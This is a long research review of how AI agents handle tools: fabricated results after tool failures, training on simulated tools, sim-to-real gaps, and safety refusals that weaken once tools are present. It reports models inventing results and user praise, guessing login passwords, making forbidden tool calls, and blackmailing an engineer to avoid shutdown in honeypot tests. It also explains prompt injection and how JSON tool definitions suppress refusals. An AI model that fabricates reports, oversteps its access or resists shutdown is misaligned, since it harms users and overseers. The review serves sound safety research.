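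A model can still invent a result when a tool runs but returns nothing usable. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,024 questions about fictional company data, such as the balance of a particular account, and made sure that the tool's response never contained the answer. The main analysis covers Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies to the 688 questions that the tool should have been able to answer. The researchers instructed the model to base its answer on the returned value. They counted a reply as dishonest if it presented a value that the tool's response didn't support, or if it refused and gave a false reason. They found that 14.1% of replies were dishonest, nearly all because they presented an unsupported value.

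| What the tool returned | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|
| An error or timeout, labelled as an error | 0.0% |
| Status "ok", response cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| Status "ok", no data | 8.1% |
| Status "ok", needed field missing | 14.0% |
| Status "ok", value out of date or unavailable | 18.6% |
| Status "ok", garbled value | 23.3% |
| Status "ok", value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 45.3% |

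Some of these replies only passed on the garbled text as if it were the balance, which is a milder fault than making up $4,182.30. Adding one sentence that required the model to write either OK or FAILED before answering cut the share of dishonest replies to 0.87%. Sethi and colleagues checked the standard prompts of nine frameworks for building agents and found that none covered what to do when a tool fails.

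A clear error message protects less well against wrong answers in longer tasks. Kaynar and colleagues ran four models through 30 tasks on real files and databases, with nine kinds of fault, for a total of 2,100 faulty runs. Runs still ended in a confident wrong answer 15.3% of the time when the operating system refused access to a file, and 14.7% of the time after a timeout. This is probably because an agent with several tools can continue past the error, gather other data and build a wrong answer from it.

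The plainest form of the problem, a closing account that contradicts what the model did, looks rare in the newest models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, reports that an automated check flagged such contradictions in 0.59% of attempts by Opus 4.6 and 0.18% by Mythos 5.1 on a comparable set of training tasks. The check flags only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are higher. Anthropic also found a case in internal use where Fable 5.1 was counting consecutive alerts that no human had answered. It reported that a user, whose name it made up, had told it "well done Claude!", and it reset the counter. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6, as quoted by R&D World, describes similar cases of the model "fabricating research results".

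### Feedback and reliability

Returned results are also how a model finds out that a step has gone wrong. Take a task of 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of success. If nothing ever reveals an error, every step has to work first time, and the chance of that is

$$0.95^{20}\approx 0.36$$

Now suppose that the tool results expose 80% of errors and the model retries each exposed step once, again with a 95% chance. A step then succeeds with probability $0.95+0.05\times0.80\times0.95=0.988$, and the whole task with probability

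$$0.988^{20}\approx 0.79$$

| Errors noticed and retried once | Chance that all 20 steps succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 59% |
| 80% | 79% |
| All | 95% |

More retries add little. When 80% of errors are noticed, allowing unlimited attempts raises the chance of success only from 79% to 81%, because the unnoticed errors remain.

These figures assume that steps succeed or fail independently and that each retry is a fresh chance, but neither is quite true. If every step is certain to succeed in half of the tasks and has a 90% chance in the other half, the average per step is still 95%, but 56% of tasks now succeed without feedback. Retries often fail for the same reason as the first attempt. Six of the nine faults that Kaynar and colleagues used were persistent, so repeating the call could never work and the agent had to find another way to get the data.

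The 80% is the more doubtful number. Coding is a favourable case because many mistakes there produce an error message. *StateMirror* (2026) searched 80,036 runs of a coding agent and confirmed 9,595 hallucinated tool calls. About half failed when executed, and the harness rejected the rest. The search looked for those failures, so it would have missed any mistaken call that ran without an error.

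Gurram tested this kind of mistake by changing one argument in the model's first tool call, after the model had written it, to a valid but wrong one, such as Manchester instead of London. The model then received the weather for the wrong city and carried on. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with and without the swap, the share of wrong outcomes rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the 376 pairs where every call in the altered run executed without error, it rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Gurram reports that the model rarely noticed the wrong result and repeated the call correctly. A newer model might well do better, but 80% looks optimistic for errors that return plausible data.

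A model can also use extra computation to reread its work without a tool result, which helps when a mistake contradicts something in the context. Kaynar and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Huang and others in which such self-correction often made answers worse when the model had nothing external to check against. Kaynar's team instead compared the agent's answer with its tool results, mostly using ordinary code, while a second model checked for problems such as repeated failing calls. This raised correct outcomes from 45.6% to 56.3% of faulty runs and cut confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8%.

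### False results and lasting effects

A tool result can be wrong even though it comes from outside the model. Educated Guesswork's temperature tool always returned 25, so its results gave no information about the weather. Incomplete results are more misleading because they are mostly right. In one of Kaynar and colleagues' runs, a database query returned only half the rows, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the answer was $48,750. Faults of this kind led to a confident wrong answer in 38.3% of runs, more than any other fault. When a fault had cut short or garbled the data, the agent repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs, because nothing about the response looked like a failure.

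Someone may also have written the result to mislead. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker places instructions in a web page, an email or a file, hoping that a model will read them through a tool and follow them. A model that invents its search results is safe from this attack because no outside text enters its context, whereas a real search can bring in hostile text along with evidence. Anthropic tests for such attacks separately in coding, computer use and web browsing, and reports that Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model so far on one outside benchmark. That result only shows how the model compares with other Anthropic models, so the harness's permission checks still matter.

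Tool calls also have real effects. If the model writes that order 4417 is cancelled without calling `cancel_order`, it misinforms the customer and the parcel still goes out. Calling the tool with the wrong order number cancels someone else's purchase. Anthropic's audits measure "reckless tool-use", which covers consequential actions that go beyond the user's request and could have side effects that are hard to reverse.

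A model that types a guessed password into a real login form may open the account, while the same guess in a chat reply is only a bad suggestion that a person can ignore. Anthropic gave its models computer tasks that began at a login screen but supplied no login details. Every production model it tested tried to get some in every run, typically by guessing common ones such as "admin" and "admin123". Anthropic traced the habit to training tasks that also lacked login details and in which guessing had worked.

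Side effects also limit the benefit of retrying. In the calculation above, the model can safely repeat a failed step, as it can with a lookup. But a payment request that times out may have gone through, and a second attempt would then charge the customer twice.

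## How well practice with simulated tools transfers

Training an agent by reinforcement learning can take millions of tool calls, and live services are slow, charge for each call and limit how many a user can make. Developers therefore often train agents on simulated tools, but this doesn't guarantee that the agents will work well with real ones.

Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* that simulated results don't have to be true. Their example is a weather tool. Suppose it returns light rain and 52°F for Seattle on a day that was sunny. The agent can still learn to choose the weather tool, fill in the right city and date, read the fields of the reply and give an answer that matches them. It doesn't learn the false weather, because developers normally leave tool results out of the text that the model learns to predict. The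 agent needs accurate weather data only after training, when a real service can supply it.

Simulators also let developers choose what goes wrong. The one in *ParaAgent* (2026) adds rate limits and network failures so that the agent can practice handling them.

The weather argument is weaker for tools that change things. Suppose a language model simulates the online shop's database and the agent cancels order 4417. When the agent looks the order up two steps later, the simulator, which keeps no record of the order, returns "packed". After many such episodes, the agent could learn to cancel every order twice or not to bother checking. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) adds that RL becomes unstable if a simulator responds differently to the same action in the same state.

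A simulator can also leave out failures that matter. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) gives the examples of an account with too little money and an expired coupon. A simulator that returns prewritten replies misses these failures because they depend on the current state of the account or shop. Vague error messages also do harm, because an agent that has only seen "invalid request" has had no practice using an error that names the faulty field.

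### Simia

*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways of replacing tools with a language model, both under the name Simia.

The first produces examples for supervised fine-tuning. It starts from "seed" *trajectories*, which are full records of one task each, with the model's text, its tool calls and the results in order. A model first discards seeds that are incomplete or illogical. Then an OpenAI reasoning model, either GPT-5 or o4-mini, receives one seed along with the tool descriptions and the rules of the job. It writes a new trajectory in one go, including the customer's messages, the agent's reasoning, the tool calls and the tool results, without running any tools. Ordinary code then repairs broken JSON and throws out trajectories that call nonexistent tools.

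That code can't check whether the results make sense. A subtler risk comes from having one model write both sides. The agent's part can use facts the tool hasn't returned yet, much as the expert in the prize game acted on knowledge the learner lacked.

In the second method, the agent makes its own tool calls during RL, and o4-mini simulates the environment. For each call, o4-mini uses the tool descriptions, the history and a reference trajectory to generate a result or an error. At the end, the reward is 1 if o4-mini judges that the agent completed the task and 0 if not.

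The main test was τ²-Bench, in which an agent handles customer-service requests for an airline and a shop. Li and colleagues report these success rates for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters:

| Further training | Airline | Retail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 31.6 | 23.8 |
| 5,000 seed trajectories | 22.7 | 48.7 | 35.7 |
| 90,000 simulated trajectories | 46.7 | 51.9 | 49.3 |
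| The same 90,000, then RL with simulated tools | 49.0 | 52.9 | 51.0 |

The rise from 35.7 to 49.3 does not show that simulated trajectories are better than the seeds, because they outnumbered the seeds 18 to 1. The gain is also almost entirely in the airline half, where seeds were scarcer (about 1,500, against 3,500 for retail). The gain from RL is small, and 2.3 points in the airline half is only about one of its 50 tasks.

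In a fairer comparison, another open model, Qwen2.5-7B, was trained on seed and simulated sets of equal size, with 5,000 trajectories in each for τ²-Bench. It scored higher on τ²-Bench with the simulated set than with the seeds, and about the same on two other benchmarks. So the made-up tool results did no obvious harm, at least when a good model wrote them. The choice of that model mattered a lot. Qwen2.5-7B averaged about 35 on τ²-Bench after training on 15,000 trajectories from GPT-5, but only about 24 after training on 15,000 from o4-mini, which is worse than the 30.4 it reached with the 5,000 seeds.

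Li and colleagues compared RL in simulated and real environments only on OfficeBench, a set of tasks that involve documents, spreadsheets, calendars and email. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B completed 57.8% of tasks that needed two applications and 27.3% of those that needed three. RL in the benchmark's own software raised these figures to 60.8% and 28.6%, while RL with o4-mini simulating the software raised them to 64.7% and 34.5%.

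Surprisingly, the agent learned more from the simulated software than from the original. Li and colleagues attribute this to the error messages. When an agent tried to book a meeting at a bad time, the original software returned a short, fixed failure message, while o4-mini generated one explaining that the meeting overlapped with a lunch break. The agent apparently didn't come to depend on these explanations, since it scored higher on a benchmark that doesn't provide them. But o4-mini's prompt for OfficeBench included the data for each task, so it wasn't simulating the tools from their descriptions alone. The "real" environment was also a benchmark's software rather than a calendar that a company uses.

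Tang and colleagues later tested the Qwen3-8B model that the Simia team had released and got much weaker results. On τ²-Bench, it scored higher than the original Qwen3-8B on airline tasks (38.0 against 24.0) but lower on retail tasks (35.1 against 43.0). The average gain across these two domains was about 3 points, compared with the 27 that Li and colleagues had found. In telecom, a domain missing from Simia's seeds, the score fell from 15.8 to 3.5. The largest drop was on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a general test of tool calling, where the score on multi-turn tasks fell from 39.9 to 2.0.

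Tang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and their score for the untrained model was about 10 points higher than the Simia team's, so the two set-ups clearly differed. Part of the BFCL drop may come from a mismatch in how the model formats its calls, which also affected other trained models in the same comparison. Even so, the retest suggests that Simia taught Qwen3-8B a good deal more about one airline's help desk than about using tools in general.

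### Smaller simulators

Tang and colleagues' own method, TRUSTEE, uses one 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, for the whole environment. The model generates each task, simulates the user and the tools, and judges the outcome. The tools exist only as names and descriptions, mostly of real web services. As the agent improves, the software makes the tasks harder by offering more tools, making the simulated user vaguer and judging more strictly.

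When Qwen3-8B was both the agent and the simulator, the agent's BFCL score on multi-turn tasks rose from 39.9 to 46.4. Its τ²-Bench scores rose by only two or three points in each domain, well within the margin of error. The model can learn from a copy of itself because the copy has the user's goal and the list of expected tools in its context, while the agent has to work them out. Hiding the goal from the simulator reduced the BFCL score to 43.0. Using a simulator with 397 billion parameters instead of 8 billion reduced it to 41.3.

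TRUSTEE did worse with tools that keep state, such as a database that the agent can change. After Tang and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen3-8B on such tools, it scored 1.0 on multi-turn BFCL tasks, compared with 7.9 after training on the usual tools. The set of stateful tools was much smaller, which may explain some of the difference. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much stronger model, rated the simulated stateful tools as more realistic than the usual ones (4.82 out of 5, compared with 3.77), so a judge model's ratings were evidently a poor guide to what the agent would learn.

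None of the results so far involves a live service. The airline in τ²-Bench is a program with an invented database, and a language model plays its customers. BFCL's "Live" subset is named for its user-contributed questions, not for live tools. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) reports that its language model scored 60 on τ²-Bench after training only on simulated trajectories. That is a good score, but it only shows transfer from one simulation to another.

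In *GTM*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, also called GTM, to imitate more than 20,000 tools. They then trained agents through RL with either GTM or the actual tool, and tested every agent on the actual tool.

| Tool | Before RL | Trained on actual tool | Trained on GTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 0.328 | 0.424 | 0.418 |
| Document retrieval | 0.21 | about 0.41 | 0.34 at best, then collapsed |
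| Checker for graphics-chip code | 0% | 8% | 5% |

The first two rows give accuracy in finding information, and the third gives the share of tasks in which the agent's code ran at least as fast as the standard version. The search tool was Jina, a commercial service, so the first row is evidence of transfer to a live tool. Simulation is attractive because it is faster. Each training step took 105 seconds with GTM and 661 with Jina.

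The retrieval tool was unlike anything in GTM's training. When GTM simulated it, the agent improved for about 40 steps, and then its accuracy collapsed as GTM's errors accumulated. Ren and colleagues avoided this by using GTM for the first 30 steps and the actual tool for the remaining 70. This matched the results of training on the actual tool throughout, but saved only about 15% of the time. To simulate the code checker, GTM first needed extra training on the actual checker's recorded outputs.

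In the search and retrieval experiments, GTM also had the correct answer to each question when it wrote its simulated results. Developers usually have those answers because they need them to score the agent, but a simulator that works from them may return more helpful pages than a real search engine.

Results from ZeroSearch, an earlier method that simulates only the search engine, also suggest that practice with simulated tools can transfer. According to Tang and colleagues, agents trained with a 7-billion-parameter model simulating the search engine did about as well as agents trained with real search, and those trained with a 14-billion-parameter model did better. Web search is especially easy to simulate, because a search changes nothing and many different results pages would be plausible. *SynthTools* (2025) covers a wider range of simulated tools and reports gains on several benchmarks,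 including ones with real web services, but concludes only that the skills "may transfer to some real environments".

Other tools may be harder to imitate. Ren and colleagues compared GTM's training tools with more than 39,000 entries in an online marketplace for Model Context Protocol tools and found an overlap of just over 20%. The marketplace tools with no counterpart were mostly tied to a particular service, such as Slack, Discord or GitHub.

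### Where simulations differ from reality

Robotics researchers have long known that a robot trained in simulation may stumble in the real world. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, apply their framework to language models. For an agent $\pi$, the gap is

$$G(\pi)=\psi_s(\pi)-\psi_r(\pi)$$

where $\psi_s$ is its score in simulation and $\psi_r$ its score on the same measure in reality. They trace the gap to differences in *observation* (what the agent reads), *action* (which tools it can call), *transition* (what each call does and returns) and *reward* (what counts as success). The paper is a research agenda and doesn't measure $G$, but other studies have measured parts of it.

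#### Transition: state and errors

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, can simulate a tool. Each model received the complete stored data, a tool call and the tool's source code. It had to write the tool's reply and list every change to the data. The researchers then ran the actual code to get the correct answers.

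| Changes to the stored data | Test cases | Data exactly right | Reply exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99–100% | 66–84% |
| 1–2 | 50 | 22–50% | 10–96% |
| 3–6 | 200 | 8.5–17.5% | 12.5–81.5% |
| 7–12 | 50 | 4–28% | 8–74% |

Each range runs from the worst of the seven models to the best. The very low reply scores are partly due to formatting, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 often left the outer wrapper off otherwise correct replies.

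The models simulate tool calls reliably when nothing changes, but poorly when a call changes several things at once. Cancelling an order in a real shop might update its status, put the item back in stock, start a refund and add a line to a log. A simulator could return the right confirmation but fail to update the stock. In test cases with three or more changes where the data came out wrong, four of the models still wrote exactly the right reply 50–64% of the time. An agent in training would see no sign of the error unless a later call depended on the missing change.

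The scoring is harsh because one wrong field fails the whole case, even if it is a timestamp that the tool reads from a clock and no model could predict. Many such errors would do an agent no harm. The seven models also answered without step-by-step reasoning, which Simia's simulators used. On the other hand, the seven models had the tool's code and its exact data, while many simulators get only a description and the conversation so far.

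Keeping the state in ordinary code avoids much of this trouble if the code behaves like the real tool. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MCP-Persona* for Lark, a workplace app for messages and calendars. They called the real app's tools from test accounts, including with deliberately faulty calls, and a language model used the recorded responses to write Python programs that imitate those tools. They built a second simulator from Lark's documentation alone for comparison, then replayed 50 real interactions, half of which had succeeded.

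The simulator built from documentation matched Lark on whether a call should succeed in 29 of the 50 cases, little better than chance. It rejected 13 of the 25 valid calls and accepted 8 of the 25 invalid ones. The simulator built from recorded calls matched Lark in 47 cases. It also reproduced Lark's specific error codes, while the documentation-based one returned generic messages. Fifty cases from one app is a small test, but the difference is very large and suggests that a realistic simulator needs at least some access to the real tool, which makes simulation less convenient.

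#### Observation: users and languages

Many agents talk to a user as well as call tools, and in training and testing another model often plays the user. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, with 451 people. The tools, the 165 tasks and the agent (GPT-5.2) stayed the same. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks when the customers were people. Most general-purpose models were easier customers than people, and with some of them the agent reached 77.8%. So the simulated customer alone can account for up to 14 points of $G$.

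Differences between the simulated and human customers in the transcripts may explain this. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short and 49% were polite, compared with 29% and 15% for people. People also gave less information at the start and complained more when the agent made mistakes. An agent that trains with simulated customers therefore has little practice getting an order number from an annoyed customer. The 451 people were paid to play a role, and customers with real money at stake might well be even more difficult.

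Better instructions didn't fix the problem in a small trial. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in their study, and some of its behavior became more like theirs, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Four models that other researchers had built to imitate people did no better. Agents succeeded less often with these models than with people, probably because the models had trouble following the task.

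The requests an agent reads can also differ in language between practice and real use. Liu, Chen and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5's error rate in tool calling rose from 13.5% with English requests to 28.5% with Chinese ones, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models usually understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in an argument in Chinese where the tool required English. An agent that practiced with a simulated tool that accepts either language would not learn to avoid this mistake.

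#### Action: too many tools

A training task may come with a handful of clearly different tools, whereas a real workplace can have dozens that overlap. Wang and colleagues gave agents either every tool in their benchmark or only those from the apps that a task needed. GPT-5 carried out 29% of steps correctly with the full list and 46% with the shorter one. But its score on a second measure hardly changed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly worse on the first measure with the shorter list. These tools were simulated too, but the clutter came from imitating real apps.

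#### Reward: what counts as success

In τ-bench, a program checks whether the agent succeeded by comparing the final database with the expected one. Zhou and colleagues asked the people who had played the customers whether they thought the agent had succeeded. These people considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the program had marked as failures. They considered it a failure or only partly successful in 33% of those that the program had marked as successes.

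Customer satisfaction can be misleading, because someone may be delighted with a refund that the airline's rules forbid. But an agent that learns only from the program's grading gets no credit for a valid solution that the benchmark's designers didn't think of, and no penalty for being tiresome to deal with. Simulated tools usually leave out money and time as well. An agent trained where every call is free and instant has had no reason to prefer one cheap lookup to ten expensive ones.

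## Whether behaviour learned in chat carries over to tool calls

An agent trained on simulated tools has at least practiced making tool calls, but much of the training that teaches models to behave well has used only conversations without tool calls. In this *chat-only training*, the task usually ends after a single reply. Developers relied on it to teach models to refuse dangerous requests and protect private data, and then gave the same models tools.

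If a stranger asks the online shop's model for another customer's home address, a model without tools has no address to give, so a refusal is enough. Once the shop adds a `get_customer` tool, the model can refuse without calling it, fetch the address and share it, or fetch the address and then refuse to share it. The refusal learned in chat might well carry over, since the same weights produce both replies and tool calls. But chat-only training makes refusals likely in contexts that look like chats. A context full of tool definitions looks different, and it makes a tool call likely, which was never the case in the training conversations.

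### Refusals and forbidden calls

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models with mock tools in six regulated fields, including medicine, finance and law. Each field had seven requests for the model to misuse its tools, most of them worded to get around safety training. The system prompt was neutral, encouraged tool use, or told the model to check that an action was authorized before calling any tool. Ordinary code compared each call with a list of forbidden actions. A run counted as a "gap" if the model attempted a forbidden call but its final reply was a refusal that contained no personal data.

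The experiment produced 17,420 usable runs, including runs on harmless requests as a control. With the safety instructions, 219 of about 4,500 runs on the forbidden requests showed a gap, including some from every model.

| Model | No forbidden call, neutral prompt | No forbidden call, safety prompt | Gap, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 7% |
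| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 7% |

The 219 cases are weaker evidence than they seem. Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the final reply, which the model wrote after its calls had returned. If a model fetched a patient's record, saw what it was and declined to pass it on, the case would therefore count as a gap. They argue that the call itself is the violation, which is reasonable for a real patient database, but the refusal would still have kept the data from the user. Every run also included tools, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would have refused the same requests in plain chat.

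A run with no tool calls also counts as safe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no calls in 74% of runs with the neutral prompt, which explains most of its lead. In runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11–24% of the time.

Some individual runs are harder to explain away. GPT-5.2 sometimes wrote "[REDACTED]" in its reply while its tool calls contained the actual personal data. In one run, Claude correctly identified the prompt as an attempt at manipulation in its reasoning, but still requested four sets of production credentials, relying on the tools' own access controls to determine whether access was allowed.

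Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, did include a chat comparison. They wrote 2,304 prompts in matched groups of three: a plain chat request, a similar request with tools available, and one with tools and added pressure to comply. Half of the groups were harmful and half harmless. Five open models answered them, and code checked the calls for 20 forbidden actions, such as leaving out a required approval. The main measure covers only the harmful requests that a model refused in chat:

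$$\Delta=\frac{\text{requests refused in chat but followed by an unsafe call with tools}}{\text{requests refused in chat}}$$

| Model | Refused in chat | $\Delta$, ordinary wording | $\Delta$, added pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

A high refusal rate in chat did not predict how a model would act. Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B refused equally often, but Qwen's refusals failed to carry over to tool calls more than twice as often as Llama's. Command R's figure is low partly because it seldom uses tools. It made a call for only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. Safety instructions in the system prompt helped some models a great deal. With them, $\Delta$ fell from 25% to 3% in Gemma but stayed at 39%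 in Qwen.

In the matched requests, however, the versions with tools also ask for particular tools by name, so either the wording or the tools could be responsible for the difference.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, studied a simpler decision, whether to fetch a web page. They gave seven open models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, a single tool for doing so. Each of 296 harmful requests included the address of a relevant page. Depending on the model, the tool was called for 8% to 90% of these requests, compared with 95–100% when the request was to summarize the same page. The models therefore called the tool less often when a request was harmful, though for some the difference was small. In 33.6% of the calls for harmful requests, the model also wrote a refusal in the same turn. This share ranged from none for Mistral-7B to 47% for Mistral-Nemo-12B.

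Reading a web page harms nobody by itself, so Nawal and colleagues also had a judge model score the answers, whether or not the model had used the tool:

$$P(\text{harm})=P(\text{call})\,P(\text{harm}\mid\text{call})+P(\text{no call})\,P(\text{harm}\mid\text{no call})$$

On average, 74.5% of the answers that followed a call were harmful. Mistral-7B made a call for only 7.8% of harmful requests, the lowest rate of the seven models, but it had the third-highest overall rate of harm. All of its answers after a call were harmful, as were 64.5% of those it gave from its weights without a call, which gives $0.078\times1.00+0.922\times0.645\approx0.67$. An agent that makes no forbidden calls may still cause harm in its replies.

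### Why refusals weaken

Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that models choose words and tool calls through partly separate internal processes, and that safety training has mostly shaped the one for words. Gupta and colleagues looked inside their five models for evidence. As a model processes a prompt, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called *activations*. Averaging the activations for harmful requests, $\mu_{\text{harmful}}$, and for harmless ones, $\mu_{\text{harmless}}$, gives a *refusal direction* $\hat r$. The refusal signal $s$ for a new prompt with activations $h$ measures how far it lies in that direction:

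$$\hat r=\frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}\rVert},\qquad s=h\cdot\hat r$$

The signal was weaker with tools than without in four of the five models, and in all five a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. In three models, the direction computed from prompts with tools was close to the one computed from chat. This looks more like one process whose signal weakens with tools than a separate process for tool calls.

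The difference in the signal between chat and tool use only partly explains the unsafe calls. When Gupta and colleagues restored the signal to its chat level, 13–34% of these calls disappeared in four of the models, mostly because the models stopped calling tools at all. In Gemma, 90% disappeared, nearly all for the same reason.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, used the same user requests in chat and agent settings, so the wording of the requests could not explain any difference in refusals. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% as an agent. To find out which part of the agent's context caused the drop, they measured how well the refusal signal separated harmful from harmless requests, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance.

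| Context for Llama 3.1 8B | Separation |
|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 |
| Chat plus a description of the agent's role | 0.933 |
| The same plus instructions for using tools | 0.891 |
| The same plus tool definitions in JSON | 0.740 |
| Definitions rewritten as plain text | 0.885 |
| Definitions in JSON, with nonsense words | 0.776 |

The format of the definitions mattered more than their content, and two other open models showed the same pattern. Pan and colleagues suggest this may be because training for tool use repeatedly pairs JSON definitions with making a call, so the format itself becomes a cue to act. Their safeguard shows the model plain-text definitions while it judges whether a request is safe, and the JSON only afterwards. Across four models, it raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests from 23.8% to 70.6%. The models had evidently retained much of their refusal training,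 but the usual format kept it from taking effect.

### Misconduct that nobody requested

In the refusal studies, the user asks for something harmful, but a model can also choose a harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic tests for this with *honeypots*, fictional scenarios that give an agent a goal and an unethical way to pursue it. In the best-known example, an agent reading a company's email learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of runs.

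In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for the Claude 4 models' misconduct. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded it, other training might have encouraged it, or safety training might have left a gap, leaving the models to fall back on what they had learned in pretraining. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of the safety training had been ordinary chat, with no tool use.

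Some of the evidence comes from a scaled-down rerun of the training on a smaller Claude model. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that the misconduct rate fell only slightly and soon levelled off. Misconduct was also more common when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model was treating the scenario as a story and continuing it the way stories about AI often go.

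This is good evidence that the old safety training didn't cover such situations. It doesn't show that the training needed to include tool calls, and the most effective fix in the same study included none.

### Advice that changed actions

Kutasov and colleagues first generated thousands of scenarios resembling the honeypots and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that avoided the misconduct. This lowered the average misconduct rate on three honeypot tests only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses in which the model also discussed its values and the ethics of the situation, and training on these reduced misconduct far more.

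For comparison, they built a set of chats in which the user has the dilemma and the model gives advice, with no tools to use. In one, a security engineer for a power grid asks whether automated defenses should be allowed to cut off more of the network without human approval. The model declines to recommend a number, asks what caused an earlier automated blackout, and suggests automatic action for small, reversible steps and human approval for serious ones.

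| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct on honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Scenarios, misconduct avoided | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More scenarios, with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Chat advice | 3 million | about 1% |
| Chat advice without the final rewrite | not given | 19% |

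Training on three million tokens of chat thus worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of scenarios built to resemble the test. According to the study's introduction, the advice reduced misconduct "to zero", but the detailed results suggest a rate of about 1%. The chat-trained model also did best on a broader automated check for misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on the scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those scenarios.

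The last row of the table matters most for whether chat training transfers. As the final step in preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each reply to follow Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the chats barely helped. So chat training can change how a model acts, but only if the replies teach behaviour worth transferring. Kutasov and colleagues describe this step only for the advice, not for the scenarios, so some of the 28-fold reduction in tokens may come from better writing.

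Another experiment added tool definitions to chats used in reinforcement learning. The user's messages were unchanged, and the tools were never useful for answering them. The team writes in the introduction that this "substantially reduced" misconduct, but in the results section they call the effect "small but significant" and report that the model improved faster on the honeypots during training. Anthropic's shorter account uses the same cautious wording. "Small" is the better description, and the tool definitions may account for only part of the effect, because the team also made the system prompts longer and more varied. Pan and colleagues' results suggest why the definitions might help. If a model has learned to treat JSON definitions as a cue to act, refusing requests during training while those definitions are present should weaken the habit, though neither team tested this directly.

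### Documents before chat

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) describe a second case in which chat training affected tool use. A *model spec* is a developer's written account of how its model should behave. Before fine-tuning, they trained models on 41 million tokens of invented documents about a spec, which explained, among other things, why fear of being shut down can distort judgment. They then fine-tuned the models on single-turn chats that followed the spec. In the test, each model managed a company's email, discovered there that it might be replaced, and had a chance to do harm to prevent this.

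| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Chats with written reasoning, no documents | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then chats | 5% | 7% |

The middle row shows that training on single-turn chats alone carried over to an agent's actions, very strongly in Qwen3-32B. With enough chats, up to 80,000, that model's misconduct rate came close to zero without any documents. Adding documents mainly made chat training more efficient, since matching the result without them took 10 to 60 times as many chats.

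Explaining the rules also helped. Li, Wichers and colleagues compared a spec of five bare rules with versions that added either reasons for the rules or more detailed rules. After training on the bare rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases. Adding detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and adding reasons reduced it to 2%.

The models in these experiments could use tools before their chat-only training, which changed what they did with that ability. For its misconduct tests, *Model Spec Midtraining* started from models that were already instruction-tuned, as one of the team explained in a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong. Claude Sonnet 4 could also use tools before its extra training.

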